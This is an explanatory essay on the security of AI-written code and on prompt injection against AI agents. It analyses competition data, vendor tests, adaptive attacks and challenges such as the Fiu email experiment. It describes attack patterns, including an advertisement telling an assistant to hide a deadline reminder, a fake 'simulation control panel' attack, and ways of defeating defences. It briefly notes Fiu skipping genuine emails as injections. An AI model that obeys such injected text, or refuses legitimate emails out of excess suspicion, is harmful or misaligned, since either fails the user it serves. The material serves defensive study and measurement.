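A fair comparison would give people and AI models the same tasks and then attack both sets of programs. SusVibes can't be used for this because Zhao and colleagues chose only features that a human had first written insecurely, so the original programmers would all score zero.

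Two studies from September 2026 make more even comparisons, though neither involves attacking the code. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) had three AI assistants rewrite human-written functions from open-source projects, working only from a description of each. They then ran automated analysis tools on 787,562 pairs of human and AI versions. In Python and Java, the tools found more security problems in the AI versions, and more severe ones. In C, where programmers manage memory by hand, the AI versions had fewer high-severity memory problems. The assistants are no longer current, and unlike the human programmers, they didn't know the rest of the program.

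*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) made by five coding agents and by people from December 2024 to July 2025. Kraishan searched the added lines for suspicious patterns, such as a password written directly into the code, and found at least one in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. The rate for Claude Code was 9.5%, but its pull requests were also about eight times as large as the others.

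Agents may look better here because people gave them simpler tasks. A pattern search also can't find the flaw in the invoice page, which is a missing condition. Neither study shows whether AI-written code withstands attack better or worse than human code, and the answer probably depends on the language, the model and the task.

### A $1.78 million pricing error

Moonwell is a lending service that runs on smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money automatically. Borrowers deposit one cryptocurrency as collateral and borrow another. If the collateral is no longer worth enough to cover the loan, other people can repay debt and take collateral in exchange. A component called an oracle supplies the prices Moonwell uses to value the collateral.

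In February 2026, a change to the oracle broke the price of a token called cbETH, according to Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*. One cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether, and its market value of roughly $2,200 implies that an ether was worth about $1,960. The oracle should have multiplied the two:

1.12 × $1,960 ≈ $2,200

It left out the second number and reported a price of $1.12.

Loans backed by cbETH suddenly seemed to have almost no collateral. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* describes how bots and people rushed to take advantage. Borrowers lost 1,096 cbETH, worth about $2.4 million on the market but only about $1,230 at the oracle's price. Moonwell was left with $1.78 million in bad debt. Its monitoring system had detected the error, and strict caps stopped most new activity, but correcting the price required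 a five-day vote and waiting period that nobody could bypass.

Pull request 578, which introduced the error, lists Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author with one of Moonwell's main developers, so AI helped write the change. This doesn't show whether the model or the developer was responsible for the missing multiplication. The security auditor who first blamed Claude later softened his criticism and said even senior developers could have made the same mistake.

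Unlike the invoice flaw, this one was visible in honest use because the price was wrong for everyone. A functional test that compared it with the market price would have caught the error, but Moonwell didn't have one. Protos quotes a developer, Mikko Ohtamaa, who pointed out that Claude could have written such a test.

The two settings differ here in the size of the loss. On a website that only displayed prices, $1.12 would have been an embarrassing mistake until someone corrected it. At Moonwell, people were looking for mistakes they could turn into money, so even a brief error was likely to cause a loss. Protos reports that one attacker had apparently exploited two earlier pricing problems there, and quotes a commentator who described him as "clearly constantly scanning Moonwell for extractable value."

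### The falling cost of finding flaws

Moonwell held about $90 million, so attackers had reason to watch it. Smaller and more obscure programs used to attract less attention because a skilled person might need weeks to understand one. zkSecurity, a company that specialises in cryptographic software, calls this "accidental shelter" and warns that advanced cryptographic systems are quickly losing it.

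Anthropic measured the cost of such a search in a 2025 experiment that had AI agents look for flaws in 2,849 recently launched smart contracts with no known vulnerabilities. The agents worked on a simulated blockchain, so no real money was at risk. One run of GPT-5 over all the contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. The run found two new flaws that would have let an attacker take $3,694.

A search of this kind pays for itself if

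share of contracts with a usable flaw × average amount stolen > cost of searching one contract

With the experiment's figures, the left-hand side is (2 / 2,849) × $1,847, or about $1.30, just above the cost of $1.22. Attacking all the contracts would therefore have broken even, although 99.93% of them had no flaw that the agent could exploit. At $100 per contract, which would buy very little of an expert's time, the attacker would have lost more than $280,000. Two exploitable contracts are too few to estimate the profit reliably, but the drop in cost is large enough to matter even if the true profit is somewhat lower.

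Anthropic also tested models on contracts that real attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. Over a year, the amount that the best models could steal in simulation doubled roughly every 1.3 months, a rate that would multiply it about 600-fold in a year. This total is only a rough measure of skill because a few valuable contracts can dominate it. The contracts were also already known to have a flaw.

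An AI attacker doesn't have to be consistent to succeed if it can try more than once. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, had four older models attack the same deliberately weak server 100 times each. The best model broke into all three of the server's services in 85 runs, and the worst in 25. If the runs are independent, even the worst model would have about a 94% chance of breaking into all three at least once in ten runs. A single failed AI attack is therefore weaker evidence that a company's software is secure than the company might think.

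It is harder to tell how much real attackers rely on AI, because a theft rarely shows how the thief found the flaw. Thieves took $26 million from a service called Truebit through a pricing flaw in a contract that had been online for more than five years. According to DL News, several security researchers suspected that AI had helped to find the flaw, but nobody had confirmed this. If they are right, the contract went unexploited for five years mainly because no one had looked at it closely, as with the protocol flaws that went unnoticed for twelve and seventeen years.

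### How many flaws attackers use

More people are finding flaws. By mid-November, the number of software vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities, and that share has hardly changed.

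The low share is a good reason not to treat every flaw as an emergency. A company with 1,000 known flaws in its software should first fix those that attackers are using or can easily reach. But if the share is 1.4% in both years, the number of exploited vulnerabilities will still rise, from fewer than 700 of those recorded in 2025 to at least 1,400 of those recorded in 2026.

The 1.4% is also a share of flaws, so it doesn't measure a company's chance of being attacked. One exploited flaw in a popular product can expose thousands of companies. Public databases mostly cover widely used software, so the flaws Deng and colleagues found in individual websites usually wouldn't appear there. The owner of the invoice page can't assume that its flaw has only a 1.4% chance of being exploited, since any curious customer could find it in a minute.

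AI is finding software flaws faster than maintainers are fixing them. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic uses AI to find flaws in other organisations' software and publishes a ledger of the results. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws that the ledger marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% were fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Some of the unfixed flaws may be minor, but until someone repairs them, an attacker with a similar model could find them too. A known flaw can also bring legal duties, which the section on safety standards and EU law covers.

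### Searching before release

Developers can run the same low-effort search before attackers do. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026), agents that had written insecure code identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases when asked to review it. These agents knew enough to avoid most of their mistakes, and a review before release would have taken little work.

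Suppose that each review has an independent 70% chance of catching a given flaw. The flaw then has a 30% chance of surviving one review and a 2.7% chance of surviving three. In practice the chance after three reviews would be higher, because a reviewer that misses a flaw once is likely to miss it again. This tendency also partly protects the developer, because an attacker who uses the same model will tend to overlook the same flaws and find mostly those the developer has already fixed.

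This protection weakens when a better model comes out, because an attacker can use the new model to search old software again, and the developer has to do so first. A clean review is therefore evidence about what the models available at the time could find, and it goes out of date even if nobody changes the code.

Flaws that nobody removes can also spread. Sun and colleagues gave five agents 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. The tasks in each pair differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. The agents wrote secure code an average of 35.4 percentage points less often when the existing code was insecure. When asked to explain an insecure choice, they said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed existing code. A warning to be careful about existing code reduced the copying but did not stop it. An attacker who finds one such flaw can search the rest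 of the project for copies. A developer who fixes the flaw early also prevents later code from copying it.

Whether cheap searching for flaws favours attackers or defenders depends largely on how fast the defenders can act. A software company that reviews each change and can send out a repair within hours should benefit, because it can remove many flaws before anyone else sees the code. Moonwell knew about its error but had to wait five days to fix it. The owner of a vibe-coded website may not be able to read the code or know that it needs a review, so the site's first security test may be a stranger spending a few dollars to search it for flaws.

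## Prompt injection: how success rates grow with the number of attempts

A programmer can repair the invoice page by adding one condition to a query, but nobody knows an equally clean fix for prompt injection, a weakness in AI agents that read other people's text.

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to summarize her urgent email. Her inbox contains a reminder about a contract deadline and an advertisement. The advertisement includes a paragraph telling the assistant to mark the reminder as read and leave it out of the summary. If the assistant complies, the user reads a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline. The attacker needs only her email address, not her password or access to her computer.

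Simon Willison, whose blog introduced the term "prompt injection", defines it as an attack on applications built on top of language models. The harm depends on what the application can do, since an assistant that can read private files and send messages can also leak the files. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let an attacker steal data without the user doing anything.

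The attack works because a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's question and the text of each email as one sequence of tokens, and any of them can influence what it writes next. With a database, a programmer can avoid this problem by sending the query and the customer's input separately, so that the database never runs the input as a command. With a language model, developers can only mark where each part begins and train the model to give priority to their own and the user's instructions. Training makes the model less likely to obey an email but doesn't rule it out, and attackers can imitate the markers in their own text.

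An AI assistant that helps with email can't ignore every instruction in a message, because the user may want it to act on some of them, such as "Please send Maria the signed form by Friday." The assistant has to judge which instructions the user would want it to follow, and a skilled attacker writes text to make it judge wrongly.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) describes a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. The security company Gray Swan ran it with help from AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts to hijack 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

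The deadline email was one of 41 scenarios. In 18 the agent used tools such as email or shopping services, in 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a computer through the screen. The participant could write text in one place that an attacker might plausibly control, such as an email, a product review or a code comment. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a particular harmful action and then gave the user a final reply that didn't reveal it.

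Across all models, 8,648 hijacking attempts succeeded, a rate of 3.2%. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 attacks. The same 8,648 successes are 12.8% of those submissions.

The rates would also be higher if attacks counted as successful without being concealed. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and satisfied the concealment rules in about half of those. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts. The higher figures are the relevant ones for actions like deleting a file or making a bank transfer, because a user who notices immediately afterwards may still be too late.

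For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, even late in the competition. If participants had been running out of ideas, the success rate per attempt would have fallen. For some models it rose for a while, possibly because someone had found an effective approach and reused it.

More capable models were not reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with the models' scores on a hard science test and found only a weak correlation, which could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often.

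These percentages don't predict how often attacks succeed in real use. Participants saw the user's whole conversation with the agent up to that point and knew the exact action they had to cause. A real attacker usually doesn't know which tools an assistant has or how to refer to a particular email in the victim's inbox. The organisers also asked AI companies to switch off the filters that normally protect their products, and most of the models ran without extended reasoning.

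The competition also made attacks harder by giving the attacker only one turn, so he couldn't read the agent's reply and continue the conversation, as someone emailing an assistant could. The average also includes beginners' clumsy attempts. A few skilled participants produced a large share of the results, and a company worried about a professional attacker should pay more attention to them than to the average.

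### Reusing a successful attack

A rate of 0.5% means that participants needed about 200 attempts for each success against Claude Opus 4.5. But successful attacks can often be reused. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of them on the models they had originally worked on, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. An attacker might therefore need hundreds of attempts to find an attack, but have to send the victim only one or two.

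An attacker can make his first few hundred attempts on his own account, with an inbox he has filled himself, just as a forger could test photos against NeuralHash before sending them. The victim's assistant receives only the finished attack. A limit on suspicious emails per sender would reduce the number of attempts against the victim, but it wouldn't stop the attacker from testing on his own account. The company that runs the model might notice someone testing hundreds of injections, if it looks for this.

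Attacks that work on one model can also work on others. The researchers ran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition against all 13 models and two others. Of these attacks, 2.5% succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% against Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba.

Attacks transferred unevenly between models. The 44 attacks in the set that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model, whereas none of the attacks collected against Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Attackers can download an open model and practise on it unobserved, but what they learn may not help them much against the most resistant models. Users of other models are more exposed, since an attack that beats the best-defended model will probably work on theirs too.

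Some attacks needed only a few changed words to work in a new situation. In the most widespread family, the attacker told the agent that it was inside a simulation and gave it a fake control panel for changing the rules. One participant wrote all 63 versions of this text, which succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Participants could move between models and adapt what had worked, so the competition may exaggerate how readily attacks transfer without adaptation, although real attackers can adapt their attacks too.

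Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training models to resist prompt injection is not enough, and that developers should also restrict what an agent can do once an injection succeeds. Designs such as CaMeL are intended to do this.

### Why the formula predicts too many successes

The formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, assumes that the attempts are independent. Tests that report success rates for both single and repeated attempts show how well the formula works for prompt injection.

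When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it reported results from another Gray Swan test, which uses strong attacks collected in earlier competitions. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. With 10 attempts, at least one succeeded against 33.6% of targets, and with 100 attempts, against 63.0%. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for 15. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 adds a test of agents that use a web browser, with 10 attacks on each of 389 scenarios. The browser figures in the table are for models without extended reasoning or safeguards.

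| | Attempts | Success per attempt | At least one success, measured | At least one success, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's attacks | 10 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's attacks | 100 | 4.7% | 63.0% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, browser | 10 | 16.2% | 49.4% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, browser | 10 | 5.1% | 16.2% | 40% |
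| Claude Opus 4.6, browser | 10 | 0.5% | 2.8% | 4.8% |

The formula's estimate is too high every time because it treats every target as equally vulnerable. In the browser test, at least one attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 63 scenarios, and none succeeded in the other 326. If the model saw all the injections, about 197 attacks succeeded, or roughly three in ten of those made in the 63 scenarios. Extra attempts mostly add successes against targets the attacker has already compromised.

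A small change to the formula allows for this. Let a share *s* of the targets be vulnerable, with a chance *q* of falling on each attempt, and let the rest never fall. The share that falls at least once in *k* attempts is then

*s* × [1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ]

For Gray Swan's test of Claude Opus 4.5, *s* = 63% and *q* = 7.5% fit the results well.

| Attempts | Measured | All targets equally vulnerable | 63% vulnerable, the rest safe |
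|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

The close fit doesn't prove that 37% of the targets are safe. If each attempt on those targets had a 1 in 2,000 chance of success, the share of all targets breached after 100 attempts would be 65% instead of 63%, a difference that a test of this kind could easily miss. But after 10,000 attempts, nearly every target would have been breached. A test with 100 attempts is therefore weak evidence about what an attacker could do with thousands.

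The average can also mislead the owner of a vulnerable system. If each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success, an attacker has a 54% chance of succeeding within ten tries, far above the average of 34%. A company needs to know how vulnerable its own system is, just as a person needs to know whether they are the one in fifteen whose fake fingerprint always works.

Claude Opus 4.5's results in the public competition show the same pattern. At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, 12,000 attempts spread evenly over 37 scenarios should produce at least one success in about 30 of them, but participants succeeded in only 13. Some of the gap may be because they made more attempts on some scenarios than on others, but it is too large to support the idea that every scenario was equally hard.

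Anthropic later lowered the 63.0% success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts to 16.5%. It had corrected grading errors with Gray Swan and stopped including attacks typed by the user. The earlier numbers still show how risk can grow with repeated attempts, but they overstate the risk from a malicious email. Anthropic also introduced a new prompt injection benchmark in June 2026, so the figures for Claude Opus 5 may come from a different test and can't show how much safer it is than Claude Opus 4.5.

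### One model, several success rates

How often attacks succeed also depends on what the model is doing. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 with Shade, a Gray Swan tool that revises its attacks based on earlier results. The rates for 200 attempts are the share of the attacker's goals achieved at least once.

| Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning | One attempt | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no safeguards | 0% | 0% |
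| Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Graphical interface, with safeguards | 9.7% | 57.1% |

According to this table, a company that uses the model to edit code faces a very different risk from one that lets it click through websites and desktop programs. Some of the difference may come from the tests, because Anthropic had asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker on the graphical interface after an earlier one stopped finding successes against Claude Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning. The section on zero successful attacks discusses how much the 0% for coding proves.

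Against Claude Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning or safeguards, the earlier attacker achieved 7.1% of its goals on the graphical interface within 200 attempts, while the new, stronger attacker achieved 85.7%. A company that had accepted the model based on the first result would have underestimated a better attacker's success rate by a factor of twelve.

Anthropic warns that the simplified scenarios on the graphical interface always let the model find the injection, and expects lower success rates in real use. The test also seems to have had only 14 goals, since all the published rates for 200 attempts are multiples of one-fourteenth. The attacks apparently achieved 11 of these goals without safeguards and 8 with them. A different result for one goal would change the rate by about seven percentage points.

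The safeguards are classifiers, separate programs that look for injections in what the model reads and warn it when they find one. On the graphical interface, they cut the success rate by 45% for one attempt but only 27% for 200. The difference is larger for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, when it codes with extended reasoning. The safeguards reduced its single-attempt rate elevenfold, from 18.3% to 1.6%, but its rate after 200 attempts less than threefold, from 70% to 25% of the attacker's goals. A vendor that reports only single-attempt results therefore makes its defence look much stronger than it would be against a persistent attacker.

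The independence formula, on the other hand, would turn the 1.6% single-attempt rate into a 96% chance of success within 200 attempts, but the measured rate was 25%. A company that relied on the formula might reject a defence that holds for three-quarters of the goals. Neither the single-attempt rate nor a calculation from it can replace a test with as many attempts as the threat model assumes.

Results for later Claude models also depend on the test. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on an external Gray Swan benchmark. In another test without safeguards, according to Anthropic, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5 but only 0.93% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5.

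Extended reasoning can also make attacks less successful in one test and more successful in another. On the graphical interface without safeguards, it lowered the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts from 85.7% to 78.6%. On Gray Swan's benchmark with 100 attempts, it raised the rate from 14.8% to 21.7%. Anthropic couldn't explain the increase because it had no access to the benchmark's scenarios or the model's responses. A company that turns extended reasoning on or off after a security test should therefore repeat the test.

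### Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 and Gemini 4

The most useful recent comparison is *FrontierBreach*, in which the security company PromptArmor gave models from several companies the same test. PromptArmor hid attacks in realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. The attackers' aims included stealing data and installing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay.

| | Attack success rate | Margin of error, percentage points |
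|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |

The leaderboard doesn't include GPT-6.2, so GPT-6 Astra is the nearest available substitute. The margins of error could easily explain the gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, but not the one between Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon. Grok 4.5, the least resistant of the 22 models, had an attack success rate of 91.4%.

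Google's position has changed a lot since the public competition, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest model to hijack. The earlier 8.5% rate and the later 2.4% rate aren't directly comparable, because the tasks, attacks and scoring were all different. Dziemian and colleagues provide better evidence of improvement. They ran the same set of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, and the success rate was 45% on the older model and 16% on the newer one.

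PromptArmor labels its results "k=5", which doesn't make clear what the percentages count. The published percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 210. That could mean 42 test cases run five times each, with every run counted separately, or 210 test cases in which the attacker had five attempts. Claude Fable 5.2's 10% could therefore be either the success rate per attempt or the success rate per target after five attempts, in which case the rate for a single attempt could be as low as 2%.

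OpenAI's own figures come from a different test. Cross reports that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct injections, which arrive in the conversation itself, and 97.13% against indirect ones, which arrive in outside material such as web pages. The failure rates are therefore 0.01% and 2.87%, so indirect attacks succeeded nearly 300 times as often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar gap for an earlier model. The score for indirect injections is the relevant one for an agent that reads email, and a headline about 99.99% would be misleading.

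GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% also can't be fairly ranked against Claude Fable 5.2's 10.0%. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety and found that organisations use different threat models, attempt budgets and ways of judging success, which makes their results hard to compare. It recommends that testers fix the number of attempts in advance.

The choice of judge can also change a result considerably. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) studied jailbreaks, prompts users write to make a model break its safety rules. Another AI model usually judges whether a jailbreak worked, and its verdict on the same response may vary. When the researchers counted an attack as successful only if the judge rated the response harmful ten times in a row, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. They used older open models and a small set of prompts, so the size of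 the effect may not carry over to agents. Tests that check an agent's actions with an ordinary program, as most of the competition's scenarios did, avoid part of this problem.

The figures for the newest models are also weak evidence of how often persistent attackers would succeed. If attempts were independent, someone with 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of getting past GPT-6 Sol at least once. The same calculation gave 99% for Claude Opus 4.5, but the measured rate was 63%, so the true figure for GPT-6 Sol could be much lower. OpenAI would have to give an attacker 100 attempts at each target to measure it.

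## What a test result of zero successful attacks shows

An attack can have a success rate above zero even if it never succeeds during a security test. For example, an attack that works once in 1,000 tries will usually fail 100 times in a row. The rule of three gives a quick estimate of how high the rate could still be.

If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

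(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If 100 attempted attacks all fail, the attack success rate could still be about 3%. To show that the rate is no higher than 0.01%, a company would need about 30,000 attempts without a success.

A test that finds no successful attacks may find some when testers repeat the same requests. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2, an old and small open model. With one answer per request, none of their three judging methods found a success. By the rule of three, the true success rate could still have been 6%. They then collected 100 answers to each request, and an AI judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. The true share may be lower, because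 the judge had 100 chances per request to mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one.

### 720 attempts against Claude Code

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users to approve individual actions. In August 2026, Anthropic made Auto Mode the default on most paid plans. In this mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Other software scans web pages and files for injected instructions.

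Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. The attacks had aims such as stealing data or committing financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5 in Auto Mode. The attacks were not feeble, since 42 of 720 (5.83%) succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar mode of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

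If all 720 runs count as independent, the upper bound for each Claude model is 3/720, or about 0.4%. But the ten runs of each scenario use the same attack on the same task, and a model that resists it once will probably resist it again. If every run of a scenario gave the same result, the test would contain only 72 independent observations, and the bound would be 3/72, or about 4%.

The right bound depends on how much results vary between runs of the same scenario. In Anthropic's earlier browser test of Claude Opus 4.5, about three in ten attacks succeeded in the scenarios where any did. If the same were true here, ten runs would expose a vulnerable scenario 97% of the time. Zero successful attacks would then still be consistent with about 4% of scenarios being vulnerable and about 1.3% of attempts succeeding. Even at the lowest bound, 0.4% per attempt, an attacker who made 100 independent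 attempts would have a 34% chance of succeeding at least once.

The test also provides little evidence of how much Auto Mode itself contributed, because nearly all the resistance came from the models. With Auto Mode and other safeguards switched off, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models, which would fit two successes in 2,160 attempts. If Auto Mode made no difference, there would still be a one in four chance that both successes occurred in the runs without safeguards.

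In another test from the same announcement, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% at first, and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Some of these attacks came from a set that Anthropic never saw, so the improvement didn't come only from memorising examples. The 7% is the miss rate for the classifier alone, on attacks designed to defeat it, whereas the 720 attempts had to get past the model as well.

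### An attack outside the test

Both bounds, 0.4% and 4%, assume that future attacks will come from the same source as the tested ones. Trajectory Labs tuned its attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then ran them on the newer models. For the newer models, this was a static test, which uses a fixed set of attacks written beforehand. It was a better static test than most because Anthropic had no access to the scenarios and so couldn't have trained its models on them. But Gray Swan found in its public competition that attacks that work on weaker models often fail on stronger ones, so an attacker who practised on Claude Opus 5 itself might do much better.

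According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported later in August that targeted attempts against Claude Opus 5 in Auto Mode had succeeded in three of five, three of five and four of five runs. Fifteen runs are too few to measure a rate precisely, but if they were independent, ten successes put the rate between 38% and 88% with 95% confidence, far above either bound. The two results are compatible because Rehberger's attack was not among the 72 scenarios.

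According to Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, Anthropic replied that the behaviour was working as designed. In Crosley's fuller account, the company called Auto Mode a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, and told users to rely on isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and restricting its network access for security. Rehberger thought this reply was inconsistent with advertising an attack success rate of zero. He has a point about the headline, but the announcement also warned that Auto Mode "does not eliminate risk" and advised users to review high-stakes changes themselves.

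Anthropic's stronger argument for Auto Mode is that people are worse at blocking dangerous commands. It had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one of the approval requests contained a clearly dangerous command. The testers, who didn't know what the study was measuring, blocked it 13.6% of the time, while Auto Mode blocked 89% of the same commands. People also grew less careful, blocking only about 5% once they had seen 50 or more requests. As in the breast-screening trial, the software had to beat existing practice, and it easily did. But nobody had adapted those commands to fool the classifier, so the 89% is a guide to how well Auto Mode catches ordinary mistakes, not to how well it would stop what Rehberger did.

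### 6,000 emails and no leak

Other results of zero successful attacks have held up better. In February 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI assistant called Fiu an email address and a file of secrets, and invited the public to try to make it reveal them. Fiu ran on Claude Opus 4.6 through OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents. Its only special protection was about 15 lines of instructions, which told it never to reveal the file or run commands because of something in an email. Willison (2026) reported in June that about 2,000 people had made about 6,000 attempts and nobody had got the secrets.

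The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.05% per email. People who write several emails tend to repeat their ideas, so the bound of 0.15% per person is safer. But every attempt was on the same assistant guarding the same file. For estimating the share of such assistants an attacker could break into, *n* is 1, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 95%. In most scenarios of Anthropic's browser test of Claude Opus 4.5, no attack succeeded either, so finding one target with zero successful attacks isn't surprising.

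The attackers had only a modest incentive. According to the challenge's website (hackmyclaw, 2026), the prize reached $1,000 on February 26. At least 4,000 of the emails had arrived before then, when the prize was smaller. Anyone could take part without registering, and many participants came from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. They could attack only by email, and the organiser limited or banned anyone who sent messages automatically in bulk.

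Fiu's attackers also learned almost nothing from their failures, because Fiu didn't normally reply. Even in Gray Swan's competition, where participants could see the agent's responses, each success against Claude Opus 4.5 took about 200 attempts. Fiu's attackers averaged three attempts each. Irarrázaval's interim report, *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (2026), described most of the attacks as one-shot attempts. Irarrázaval thought a patient attacker who exchanged 20 emails with the assistant would be more dangerous than someone who sent 20 variations at once.

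The volume of attacks also made Fiu more cautious. Around the 500th email, it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. After a few hundred attacks it began to skip emails as probable injections, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. An ordinary assistant that receives a single malicious email won't have had this warning. Skipping emails would also be a failure if some of them were genuine.

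The result is good evidence that a well-trained model with simple instructions can withstand thousands of casual attackers, which would have been surprising a few years earlier. It is much weaker evidence that the model can withstand a professional with time and a real motive. Willison similarly credited the AI companies' training with making these attacks much harder, but still advised against any system in which a prompt injection could do irreversible damage.

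### Attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker studies a defence and changes the attack until it works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these defences, the attack success rates originally reported were near zero. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, got past most of them more than 90% of the time. For three defences against prompt injection, they give success rates for both non-adaptive and adaptive attacks.

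| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | as low as 1% | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | as low as 1% | over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |

One reason for the gap is that developers often build a defence using known attacks and then test it on similar ones. A result of zero then shows that the defence stops the attacks it was built to stop. The rule of three can't correct for this, since it applies only if the tested attacks are a random sample of future attacks. A static test is more informative when the system fails it, because an attack that works in a realistic test will probably work for a criminal too. This makes 42 successes in 720 attempts a clear warning.

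The figures above 90% do not predict how often real attacks would succeed. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they were testing whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much computing power that would take. When they attacked filters that screen text for injections, their program had access to the filter's confidence scores, which an outsider usually doesn't have. Attacks on one filter, PIGuard, succeeded 71% of the time. The researchers accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

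Keeping a defence secret may not help much. The defence MELON, for example, relies partly on a hidden instruction. Attacks on it succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, and 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. The automated attacks succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, and the human participants succeeded in all of them. A scenario counted for the humans if any one of them succeeded, so the typical participant may well have been less successful than the automated attacks. But this way of counting suits an assistant that reads email from strangers, because it also faces many attackers and only one needs to succeed.

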